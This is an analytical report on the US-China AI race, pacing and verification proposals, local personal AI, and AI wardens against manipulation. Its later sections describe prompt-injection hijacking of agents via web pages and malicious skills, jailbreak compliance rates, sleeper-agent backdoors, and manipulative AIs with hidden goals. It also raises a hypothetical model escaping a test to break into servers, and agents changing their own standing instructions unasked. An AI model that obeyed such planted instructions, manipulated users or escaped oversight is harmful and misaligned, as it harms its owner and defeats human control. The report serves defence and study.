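In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can use their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to develop AI more cautiously, but can slow down only by the length of that lead. If they slow down more, he expects those projects to pull ahead and take alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if China avoided those risks, he writes, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

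The American lead seems to be only about half a year. In November, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If China kept going, two 90-day waits would use up the lead. America's advantage in chips might let it regain some time, but a lead this short would allow one or two such waits, and an intelligence explosion might require many more.

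Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more factories. A better model doesn't produce drones without minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines. He asks what a lead would let one side do to the other, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

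This is a fair criticism of the claim about drones, and it also weakens the case against slowing down. If a few months' lead in AI models changes little on the battlefield, a country loses little by giving up a few months for safety.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei mentions the alignment risk first and only then considers what China could do if it avoided that risk. Bauschard's objection is stronger when he applies it to the United States. He asks why we should assume that Americans will still control their AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

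His best objection is about how China would see an American lead. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A longer lead would therefore give China a stronger reason to act, even though it would also give American developers more time for safety.

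The leader in the race might not use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner expected Washington to make a safety regime an important goal, but they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment.

### Would it be safer to arrive sooner?

In *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025), a chapter in the same RAND collection as Fearon's, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between states more stable. A race could lead to war partly because governments are uncertain about who is ahead and what AGI can do, and a faster race might shorten that period of uncertainty.

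Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could also calm relations by helping to monitor arms control agreements, reducing the errors leaders make under stress, and helping states make promises they can't break.

These benefits require AGI that works reliably, and the dangers of a race come before that. Clarity could also be dangerous, because if it became obvious that one side was months from a decisive advantage, the other would have its strongest reason to attack. Speed would help most if AGI turned out not to threaten anyone's nuclear forces, but governments don't yet know whether it will. They could also reduce some of the uncertainty by comparing test results, without going faster.

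### If only one side slows down

Perhaps the hardest objection for opponents of racing is that a country that slows down alone gives its rival the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't fully answer it. After adjusting for the dangers, they assign each country a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0, so a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing too.

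They point out that racing is no longer strictly the better choice. But with these numbers, a country that isn't certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. It loses nothing if the rival holds back, and it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

Their conclusion therefore depends on two further claims: that a country makes its rival less likely to race by not racing itself, and that cooperation has benefits of its own. Both are plausible but hard to measure. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

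Measures that don't require a country to give up its lead are much easier to defend. Sharing safety research is the clearest case, because a country can do it without stopping its own AI development. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to alignment, since no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. If one country found a method that worked, others would probably adopt it. How much sharing would help depends on whether a method that makes AI safer also makes it more useful to an enemy.

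### The laboratories' pacing proposals

By late 2026, some of the people building frontier AI were asking for limits on how fast they built it. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call Amodei made in his September essay.

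In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for a law, besides the wait between models, that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. A large company could probably afford to comply with those rules more easily than a small one. But a company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for a delay to its own best models.

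On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They propose to measure ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

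Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure doesn't capture well. His objection matters even more for an agreement with China, because rival governments would suspect each other of exploiting a poor measure, while two companies that trust each other moderately might correct it as they go.

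None of these proposals binds Chinese companies. Amodei's plan avoids that problem by keeping the delay shorter than the US lead, so it can't slow the race for long.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

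The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Chinese statement refers only to "AI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the name of the talks doesn't show that the two governments have started negotiating about AI far more capable than people.

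The plans became a little more specific in November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing AI and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American model escaped from a test and broke into Chinese servers, a quick warning through this channel might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

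Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that under one of them, neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. His account of the trip in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) doesn't mention the warning channel or shared testing methods. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military agreement would work.

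The military agreement addresses a real danger by ruling out the kind of automated launch that Rendall and colleagues fear. But a person with two minutes to approve an AI's recommendation may not add much judgement. It would also be very hard to check whether a person or a program made a decision inside a command centre.

These agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI. The US tightened its chip restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said after the meeting that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments are cooperating on accidents and military use while still competing on capability. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

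### Could each side check on the other?

A joint limit would need a way to catch cheating. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about finding one because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Inspections have historically worked best under those conditions, since inspectors can examine a weapons site without disturbing ordinary industry.

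That description doesn't fit AI in 2026 very well. Frontier companies sell their models to the public, and the same kinds of chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were doing, which might mean seeing the commercial and military secrets that each country most wants to protect.

A limit on the total size of data centres looks easier to verify than a limit on how capable a model may be. Cottier and Bye's study of the Horinger data centre shows that outsiders can estimate a large site's computing power from satellite images. But the estimate was rough, and the images couldn't show what the computers were working on. China's rented chips abroad would need separate checks.

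Even a good count of chips would become less useful over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on large data centres might therefore work for some years and then fail, as might deterrence by sabotage.

An agreement would also need a way to punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows whether a country is keeping its promise, from enforcement, which penalises a country for breaking it. They know of few concrete proposals for enforcement, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. If a violation could bring a decisive advantage within months, sanctions would have to hurt almost at once. An agreement would be much more stable if inspectors could spot a violation while the cheating country was still a year or two from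 its goal.

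## What can an AI on a personal machine do, and can its owner trust it?

Anyone with a good enough computer can run a personal AI without waiting for governments to negotiate limits on AI. Whether it protects its owner depends on how capable the model is and whose interests it serves. Running the model at home keeps the owner's data private, but the owner can learn very little from this about how the developer trained it.

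### How a model runs on a laptop

A language model can run without an internet connection. It needs only its file of weights, also called parameters, and a fairly small program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to work out which token should come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

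The main obstacle is memory. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, so 35 billion of them take up 70 GB, far more than a laptop's graphics processor can usually hold. Quantisation rounds each weight to a shorter number. At 4 bits each, the sum is:

35 billion × 4 bits = 140 billion bits = 17.5 billion bytes, or 17.5 GB

Real files are slightly bigger because they store some parts of the model at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists a Qwen model of this size at 19 GB. Rounding to 4 bits typically lowers a model's score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, by 1 to 3 points. The Qwen model scored 43 before rounding.

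The computer also needs working memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation. A graphics processor with 24 GB would have about 5 GB left for this. Long documents use up that memory and slow the model down. On recent MacBooks, speed falls by 30 to 50 percent after about 10,000 tokens.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the machine can read the model's weights, since it has to read them for every token. A 35-billion-parameter model takes up 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A MacBook Pro with an M4 Max chip reads 546 GB a second, so if it had to read the whole model each time, it could produce at most 31 tokens a second. Many newer models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token needs only a small part of the weights. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen models use about 3 billion parameters per token, or 1.5 GB. The whole model still has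 to fit in memory, but it runs much faster.

### Buterin's laptop

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin compares three machines running Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. He finds anything below 50 tokens a second annoying and considers 90 ideal. A laptop with a 24 GB Nvidia 5090 graphics processor produced 90, a laptop with an AMD chip and 128 GB of memory produced 51, and a small Nvidia desktop computer produced 60. The last two have more memory and could also run a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters, but only at about 20 tokens a second.

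An agent program called pi lets his model use tools such as web search. He runs pi mostly inside a sandbox, where it can see only the files he has allowed. He also keeps a folder of downloaded reference material, so the model sends fewer of his questions to search engines.

Buterin lets the model message him freely, but a message to anyone else waits until he approves it. He requires this because an incoming email might contain text that tricks the model into sending scams to his contacts or giving away his data. When he tested the model with a scam email, it refused to send the email the first time and told him to reconsider the second time. He warns that future attacks could be more sophisticated. He argues that people and models tend to make different mistakes, so requiring both to approve a risky action is safer than relying on either alone.

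Buterin's model did well on familiar tasks and badly on unusual ones. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake on the first attempt, but it couldn't write some obscure cryptographic code. He gave that job to Claude, which got it right the first time. The local model also put the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 km, but the correct figure is 2,768 km. A separate local research tool was hard to install and gave bland answers.

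He concludes that laptops can already handle transcription, translation and summaries well, but are far from powerful enough for many of the tasks he cares about most, including programming. He still wants to use remote models for those tasks, with precautions to hide his identity and limit what his requests reveal.

This is the experience of one expert who wrote some of the software himself. He warns readers not to copy his tools and assume they are secure. He admits his laptops are expensive, and suggests that people who can't afford one could buy a computer with friends and connect to it remotely.

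### How far behind the frontier are laptop models?

The usual estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are for models that no laptop can hold. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached about three months earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it would need 550 GB of memory, more than four times the maximum in a MacBook Pro.

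AI models that run on a laptop are further behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

Buterin's model fits that range. On the Epoch AI capabilities index, the version Alibaba hosts scored 144.9 when it came out in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was about ten months behind, though both scores are uncertain by several points.

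By August the lag seemed to have shrunk to about five months. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives that 27-billion-parameter model a score of 52. A score of 51 on nearly the same index matched GPT-5.4, which came out in March, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026).

But the gap widened in October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index mostly around private tests, which are harder to prepare for. On the old index, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52, compared with 60 for the best closed model in June. On the new one, it scored 20, and the best closed model scored 58. Newer closed models explain some of the change, but the small model clearly looked better on the old tests than on the new ones.

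Nobody has published how many months laptop models lag on the new index. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models of all sizes and finds them 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Adding that four-month difference to August's five months would put laptop models about nine months behind. Given the earlier estimates, nine months to a year seems the best guess for late 2026, though a rough one.

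The newest laptop model is a clear improvement. *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, reports that Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December. The model, the successor to Buterin's, scores 25 on the new index, five points more than Qwen3.8 27B and only one fewer than the much bigger Mistral Large 4. But frontier models have improved too. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65, and the gap between the best laptop model and the frontier has grown from 38 points in October to 40.

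Improvements in laptops have contributed little to this progress. The most memory available in a MacBook Pro has been 128 GB since 2023, yet the best model it could run went from 10 points to 47 on an older version of the index, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*. In May 2026 the top-scoring model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and which a programmer had compressed to 81 GB. The version of its successor that Artificial Analysis tested has 552 billion parameters and would need about 157 GB at the same compression, which is more than the laptop has. People who run AI at home can use only the models that developers choose to make small enough for their machines.

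### Where the gap is widest

Laptop models seem to be furthest behind on long, realistic jobs and on factual knowledge. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the people who maintain a piece of software would accept a model's work on real programming tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports scores on this test of 15 percent for Qwen3.8 27B and 11 percent for Nanbeige4.3-33B, another Chinese model that fits on a laptop. 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, reports that the best open-weight model of any size scored 28 percent. Both laptop models did much better at automating routine work, completing about half of those tasks.

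A small model can't store as many facts as a big one. Artificial Analysis found that, on a hard test of factual knowledge, Qwen3.8 27B answered 17 percent of the questions correctly and Nanbeige 12 percent. Nanbeige declined 71 percent of them, which is sensible in an adviser. But when either model did answer, it was wrong about six times in ten. Web search can make up for some of this if the model can find and recognise reliable pages.

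Models with the same overall score can differ greatly on a particular task. Qwen and Nanbeige both scored 20 overall, but on a test of using a computer's command line, Nanbeige scored 30 percent and Qwen 6 percent. An owner who chose by overall score might get a model that was bad at the task they needed it for.

Small models can also be slow at hard tasks because they do a lot of reasoning. Qwen3.8 27B used an average of 110,000 tokens per task on the new index. Because it isn't a mixture of experts, the computer has to read all of its weights, about 15 GB, for each token. Even the newest MacBook Pro, which reads 614 GB a second, could produce at most about 41 tokens a second, so the average task would take at least 45 minutes. That might be fine for checking a contract overnight, but it's too slow to help during a phone call.

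### What local running does and doesn't guarantee

Velez and colleagues could secretly alter the assistant in their experiment because it ran on servers they controlled. To do the same to a local model, a developer would have to persuade people to download a new version. What the owner types also stays on the machine, except for what web searches and other online tools send out.

The owner can't tell from a model's file what the developer taught the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. A model might have learned to praise a government or a company's products, and it would keep doing so on a laptop with no internet connection.

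### Political slant and weak security

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and found that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. This hardly matters for a task like translating a recipe, but it would matter a great deal to someone in Taipei who relied on such a model to judge messages about Taiwan during a crisis.

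American models have leanings too. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. Most scored left of centre. Questionnaires are a crude measure, because few people ask their assistant to fill one in, but the result suggests that a model can pick up a slant even if nobody intends it.

CAISI also found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. This is a serious weakness for the owner of a personal AI, because someone else could use the assistant against them.

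The same model also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. This mostly endangers other people and poses little risk to an owner who never asks for help with a crime.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls against China, so it had some reason to look for faults in Chinese models. An independent test suggests that nationality isn't the whole explanation. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on several models. DeepSeek R1 blocked none of them, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 also failed to block 96 percent, while OpenAI's closed o1-preview failed to block 26 percent.

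Some weaknesses appear only in particular circumstances. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19 percent of ordinary tests. When CrowdStrike told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. A programmer who tested the model only on ordinary requests would not have seen this increase.

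These tests all used models that are now old, and the DeepSeek models are far too big to run on a laptop. The tests show what kinds of fault to look for, but not how common those faults are in Qwen4 or its competitors.

A developer could also hide a behaviour on purpose. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that hidden behaviour can survive the training that developers use to make models safe. It can also go undetected, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code, and tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try. An owner therefore can't rule out a hidden behaviour by testing, though this doesn't mean that any popular model has one.

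### Malicious add-ons and web pages

A model with no harmful aims can still do harm if it follows an attacker's instructions. Agents read web pages, emails and documents, and they can't reliably tell which instructions in them to ignore. Buterin quotes criticism of OpenClaw, a very popular program for running personal agents. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer asked an OpenClaw agent to summarise some web pages. One page contained instructions to download and run a program, and the agent followed them. OpenClaw agents could also change important settings, including their own standing instructions, without asking anyone.

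Attackers can also get in through add-ons called skills. A skill is a text file, often with a small program attached, that teaches an agent to do something new, such as search a particular website. One skill contained instructions for the agent to send data to a server belonging to the skill's author, and the user saw no sign of it. Security researchers whom Buterin quotes found malicious instructions in roughly 15 percent of the skills they had seen. At that rate, a person who installed ten skills at random would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one malicious one. The rate may not be typical of the skills people install, since researchers tend to look where they expect trouble.

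Running the model locally doesn't do much to prevent hijacking, and in some ways it increases the risk. The agent may have access to the owner's files, messages and passwords, and no company is watching for attacks on thousands of users at once. A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can reach, and requiring the owner to approve outgoing messages limits what it can send. However, people who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

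Neither precaution protects the owner from bad advice. Under Buterin's approval rule, a hijacked or slanted model can still present a false story to its owner as true, because the rule doesn't cover answers. That is the most important failure for an AI meant to defend against manipulation.

### Can the owner check the model?

Publishing a model's training data would help most with ordinary slant. Outsiders could see which news sources the developer used and which it left out, and could search for planted documents. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that has released a model's weights, data and training code. But training data can run to trillions of words, and people can search only for what they know to look for. To confirm that the published data produced the model, someone would have to train it again, which few organisations can afford. An owner who insists on full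 openness also has few models to choose from.

Using models from different countries is easier. An owner could ask a Chinese model and an American one the same question about Taiwan. If the answers differed, the owner wouldn't know which was right, but would know to look further. Buterin hopes many groups will maintain scam-detection models based on different principles, so that people have a real choice.

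A second model helps more if its mistakes differ from the first's. If each misses one manipulative message in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. The second adds nothing if it misses the same messages as the first. Models learn from much of the same internet text, and Chinese developers have trained some of their models on the answers of American models, so their mistakes probably overlap a lot. They may overlap least on subjects where the two governments disagree, which is where an owner worried about foreign influence most needs a second opinion.

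The choice outside China is limited, however. On the new index, the non-Chinese models Inkling 2 Mini and Meta's Muse Glimmer score 20 and 6, compared with 25 for Qwen4. Two models of Qwen4's size also wouldn't fit in 24 GB at once, so the computer would have to load them in turn.

Independent audits can measure slant and resistance to hijacking more thoroughly than an owner could. Open weights make this easier, because anyone can test the published model, and a developer can't quietly give the auditors a better one. But most people who run a model at home use a quantised copy, often made by a volunteer. An audit of the original doesn't prove that the copy behaves the same way, or that nobody tampered with it. Auditors would need to test the popular copies too, and publish a digital fingerprint of each so owners could check their downloads. Even then, they couldn't rule out a hidden trigger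 that makes the model misbehave.

### Renting a bigger computer privately

Encrypted cloud processing would give people a stronger model without letting the data centre read their messages. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, describe a prototype that uses an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to look into. It works in four steps:

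1. The user's laptop and the enclave agree on a new secret key for the conversation.
2. The enclave proves, with keys that the manufacturer built into the chips, that the hardware is genuine and is running the expected software.
3. The laptop encrypts each message and sends it.
4. The enclave decrypts the message, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The proof adds two to six seconds at the start of a conversation. After that, the slowdown depends on the size of the model. A model with 3 billion parameters ran up to 28.5 percent slower in ordinary chat use, but one with 32 billion parameters slowed by less than 1 percent on a long prompt. The method therefore has the least effect on the speed of the large models that people can't run at home.

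The user still has to trust the companies that made the demonstration's chips, Nvidia and AMD. The demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's cloud service, and nobody had audited the code. Buterin says attackers break enclaves all the time, though he thinks enclaves still greatly reduce how much data leaks. A stronger method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. It is currently so slow that anyone who could afford to run a model that way could also afford to run it at home.

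A person could combine the two approaches by having a local model handle private files and simple jobs, and pass only the hard questions to a bigger model after removing names and other details. Biderman and colleagues had earlier built a system in which a small local model shared work with a large remote one. It cut the cost of the remote model by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality.

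An enclave protects the conversation, but it doesn't make the model more trustworthy. A slanted model gives the same slanted answers in an enclave as on a laptop. The data centre's owner or host government could also switch the service off. That is most likely to happen during a conflict between the leading AI powers, so anyone who relies on an encrypted service for protection would still need a local model as a backup.

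## Can a personal AI protect its owner from a stronger AI's manipulation?

A model on a laptop is probably nine months to a year behind the frontier, so it would be the weaker side in any argument with the best AI. Vitalik Buterin thinks it could still help a lot. In *My response to AI 2027*, he considers an AI that tries to convince people that they don't need to defend themselves, and that anyone who prepares a defence is a criminal. He doesn't want people to face this persuader alone, and thinks the contest should be between it and "you plus a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer".

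Buterin objects that in the AI 2027 scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if AI becomes that powerful, the defenders will have powerful AI too. He calls his arguments speculative, and claims only that super-persuasion is far from certain to succeed.

### What the assistant would do

Suppose someone gets a message saying their bank will freeze their account tonight unless they move their savings. A personal AI could check the claim, point out that the deadline leaves no time to think, and suggest ringing the number on the back of the bank card. After its owner watched a political video, it could look up the figures and find the best case for the other side. It could also sort messages before its owner reads them, and negotiate prices with a shop's AI.

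Some tools for this already exist. Buterin mentions Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone, and shows an app checking links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. He thinks scam protection is a natural market for developing these tools. He gives no figures on how many scams the app catches.

### A weaker AI watching a stronger one

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of Buterin's idea. In the study, 120 people made decisions while chatting with an AI. In half the conversations, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker of two candidates or to pick a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden couldn't block anything, and the first AI never saw its advice.

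The manipulative AI, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model with no special training. The warden helped most with the investment decision, where it cut the manipulator's success rate by 45 percentage points. In hiring, it cut the rate by 19 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

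Manipulation therefore still worked nearly a third of the time. The warden also made people 8.6 points less likely to make the right decision when the first AI was honest. In the hiring conversations, it too often misclassified an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths as steering. Some of the added caution did little harm, though, because people who might have given an honest coding assistant access to a whole folder usually offered it particular files instead.

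Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations with AIs in place of the people, so that they could vary the warden's strength. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7 percent of conversations with no warden, 13.5 percent with a weak one and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the manipulator, so most of the benefit came from having any warden at all. Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from March 2025 that would take up about 2 GB on a laptop, was one of the two best wardens at protecting the user without too many false alarms. The manipulators it faced included GPT-5.4, which came out a year later.

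These results support Buterin, since a year is about the gap between laptop models and the frontier. But they come mostly from simulations, and Wachowiak and colleagues found that any single AI was a poor stand-in for a person. It's also unclear why the warnings worked. Just knowing a warden was there might have made people more careful. In the simulations, an instruction to be sceptical did better than some wardens but worse than several others. And because the manipulator couldn't see the warnings, it had little chance to argue against them or turn its target against the warden.

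### Checking facts and correcting beliefs

Early AI fact-checkers confirmed too few true claims to be much use. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, with 2,159 American participants, in which ChatGPT 3.5 assessed 40 political headlines. It correctly identified 90 percent of the false headlines but only 15 percent of the true ones. It labelled another 20 percent of the true headlines false and gave an uncertain answer on the remaining 65 percent. Because half the headlines were true, its overall accuracy was about 52 percent, little better than chance.

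Newer systems that can search the web do much better. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) built one with GPT-4o that correctly judged 49 of 55 news items, each a headline with a picture. Over a month, 67 people discussed such items with it, and their judgements were on average 21 percent more accurate with its help. However, the researchers had removed the six items that the AI got wrong, so the trial did not test how people would cope with those mistakes.

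The participants also became worse at judging new items without help. They were 15.3 percent less accurate in the fourth week than at the start, mostly because they missed more fakes. An assistant that weakened its owner's judgement like this would leave them more open to manipulation whenever it was wrong, switched off or hijacked.

AI can also shift false beliefs that people have held for a long time. Rani and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory and answered their reasons one by one. Belief fell by 22 percent, and the reduction lasted. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without evidence against the theory, the effect disappeared. This suggests that an assistant with accurate facts could help correct its owner's false beliefs. But a hostile chatbot can use the same method, since AI was most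 persuasive in political experiments when it gave people many facts, some of them false.

### Two hundred messages a day

Half of the conversations in the warden experiment involved a manipulative AI. Manipulation is presumably much rarer in ordinary life, so warnings would be much less reliable there.

Suppose a person receives 200 messages a day, of which two are manipulative. Their assistant catches 90 percent of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent ones. On an average day it gives

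- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 genuine alerts
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms

Only about 15 percent of the 11.7 alerts are correct. If half of the messages were manipulative, as in the experiment, 95 percent of the same assistant's alerts would be correct.

The table shows what happens if its developer improves it in different ways.

| Assistant | Genuine alerts a day | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
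|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| Catches every manipulative message | 2.0 | 9.9 | 17% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.5% of innocent messages | 1.8 | 1.0 | 65% |
| Checks only the 20 messages that ask for something important | 1.8 | 0.9 | 67% |

Catching a larger share of the manipulative messages hardly helps, because innocent messages far outnumber them. Flagging fewer innocent messages helps a great deal, but may be hard to do without missing more manipulation. The last row assumes that both manipulative messages are among the 20 that ask for money, a password or some other important step. This is reasonable for scams but not for propaganda, which often asks for nothing.

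### Who has the easier job?

An attacker, such as a government planning a campaign, could first test its messages on the same open-weight model that its targets use. If the model catches 90 percent of manipulative messages, an attacker who writes 50 versions will find about five that get past it, and can send only those. The catch rate on an ordinary test would then be a poor guide to how well the model protects anyone. Owners could make this harder by using a variety of models, or by giving their assistant private information to check messages against, such as how their relatives normally write.

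But the defender also has an advantage, because the assistant doesn't have to win the argument. It can advise its owner to wait a day, refuse, or ask for proof from someone else, and the owner can do any of these without understanding how the manipulation works. A brilliant persuader gains little if the assistant's advice is always to ring the bank before moving any money.

This is a good reason to think that a weak assistant could stop scams by a much stronger AI. The assistant would protect people less against a slow change in their political views, where there is no single moment to refuse. Delay can also do harm when the message is true, since an assistant that always required more proof would delay a real evacuation warning. And voters can't postpone an election until they have checked everything.

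### Bargaining for the owner

Negotiation puts the two AIs in direct competition, and several studies have measured what the weaker side loses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and property. When DeepSeek R1 was the seller, weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than R1 paid as a buyer, which would be up to $600 on a $30,000 car. Weaker models lost more as sellers, earning 7 to 14 percent less when R1 was the buyer.

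A personal AI would mostly buy things from companies, so the smaller loss may be more typical. But people are sellers when they negotiate a salary or sell a house, which are some of their biggest deals.

Small models also made serious mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, which would fit easily on a laptop, exceeded its buyer's budget in about 12 percent of cases. Some agents told the seller their budget when asked, and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Zhu and colleagues worry that ordinary people will use small models on their own devices to bargain with merchants' large models in the cloud.

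Those models are now old, but a later experiment found a similar gap. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. Some runs mixed the stronger Opus 4.5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38.

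The employees didn't notice. They gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and the other model in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to its prices. An owner with a weak agent might therefore never notice the disadvantage, and couldn't fix it just by telling the agent to be tougher.

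Weaker models can also waste value that both sides could have shared. In supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the best models captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains, compared with 91.0 percent for the lowest tier.

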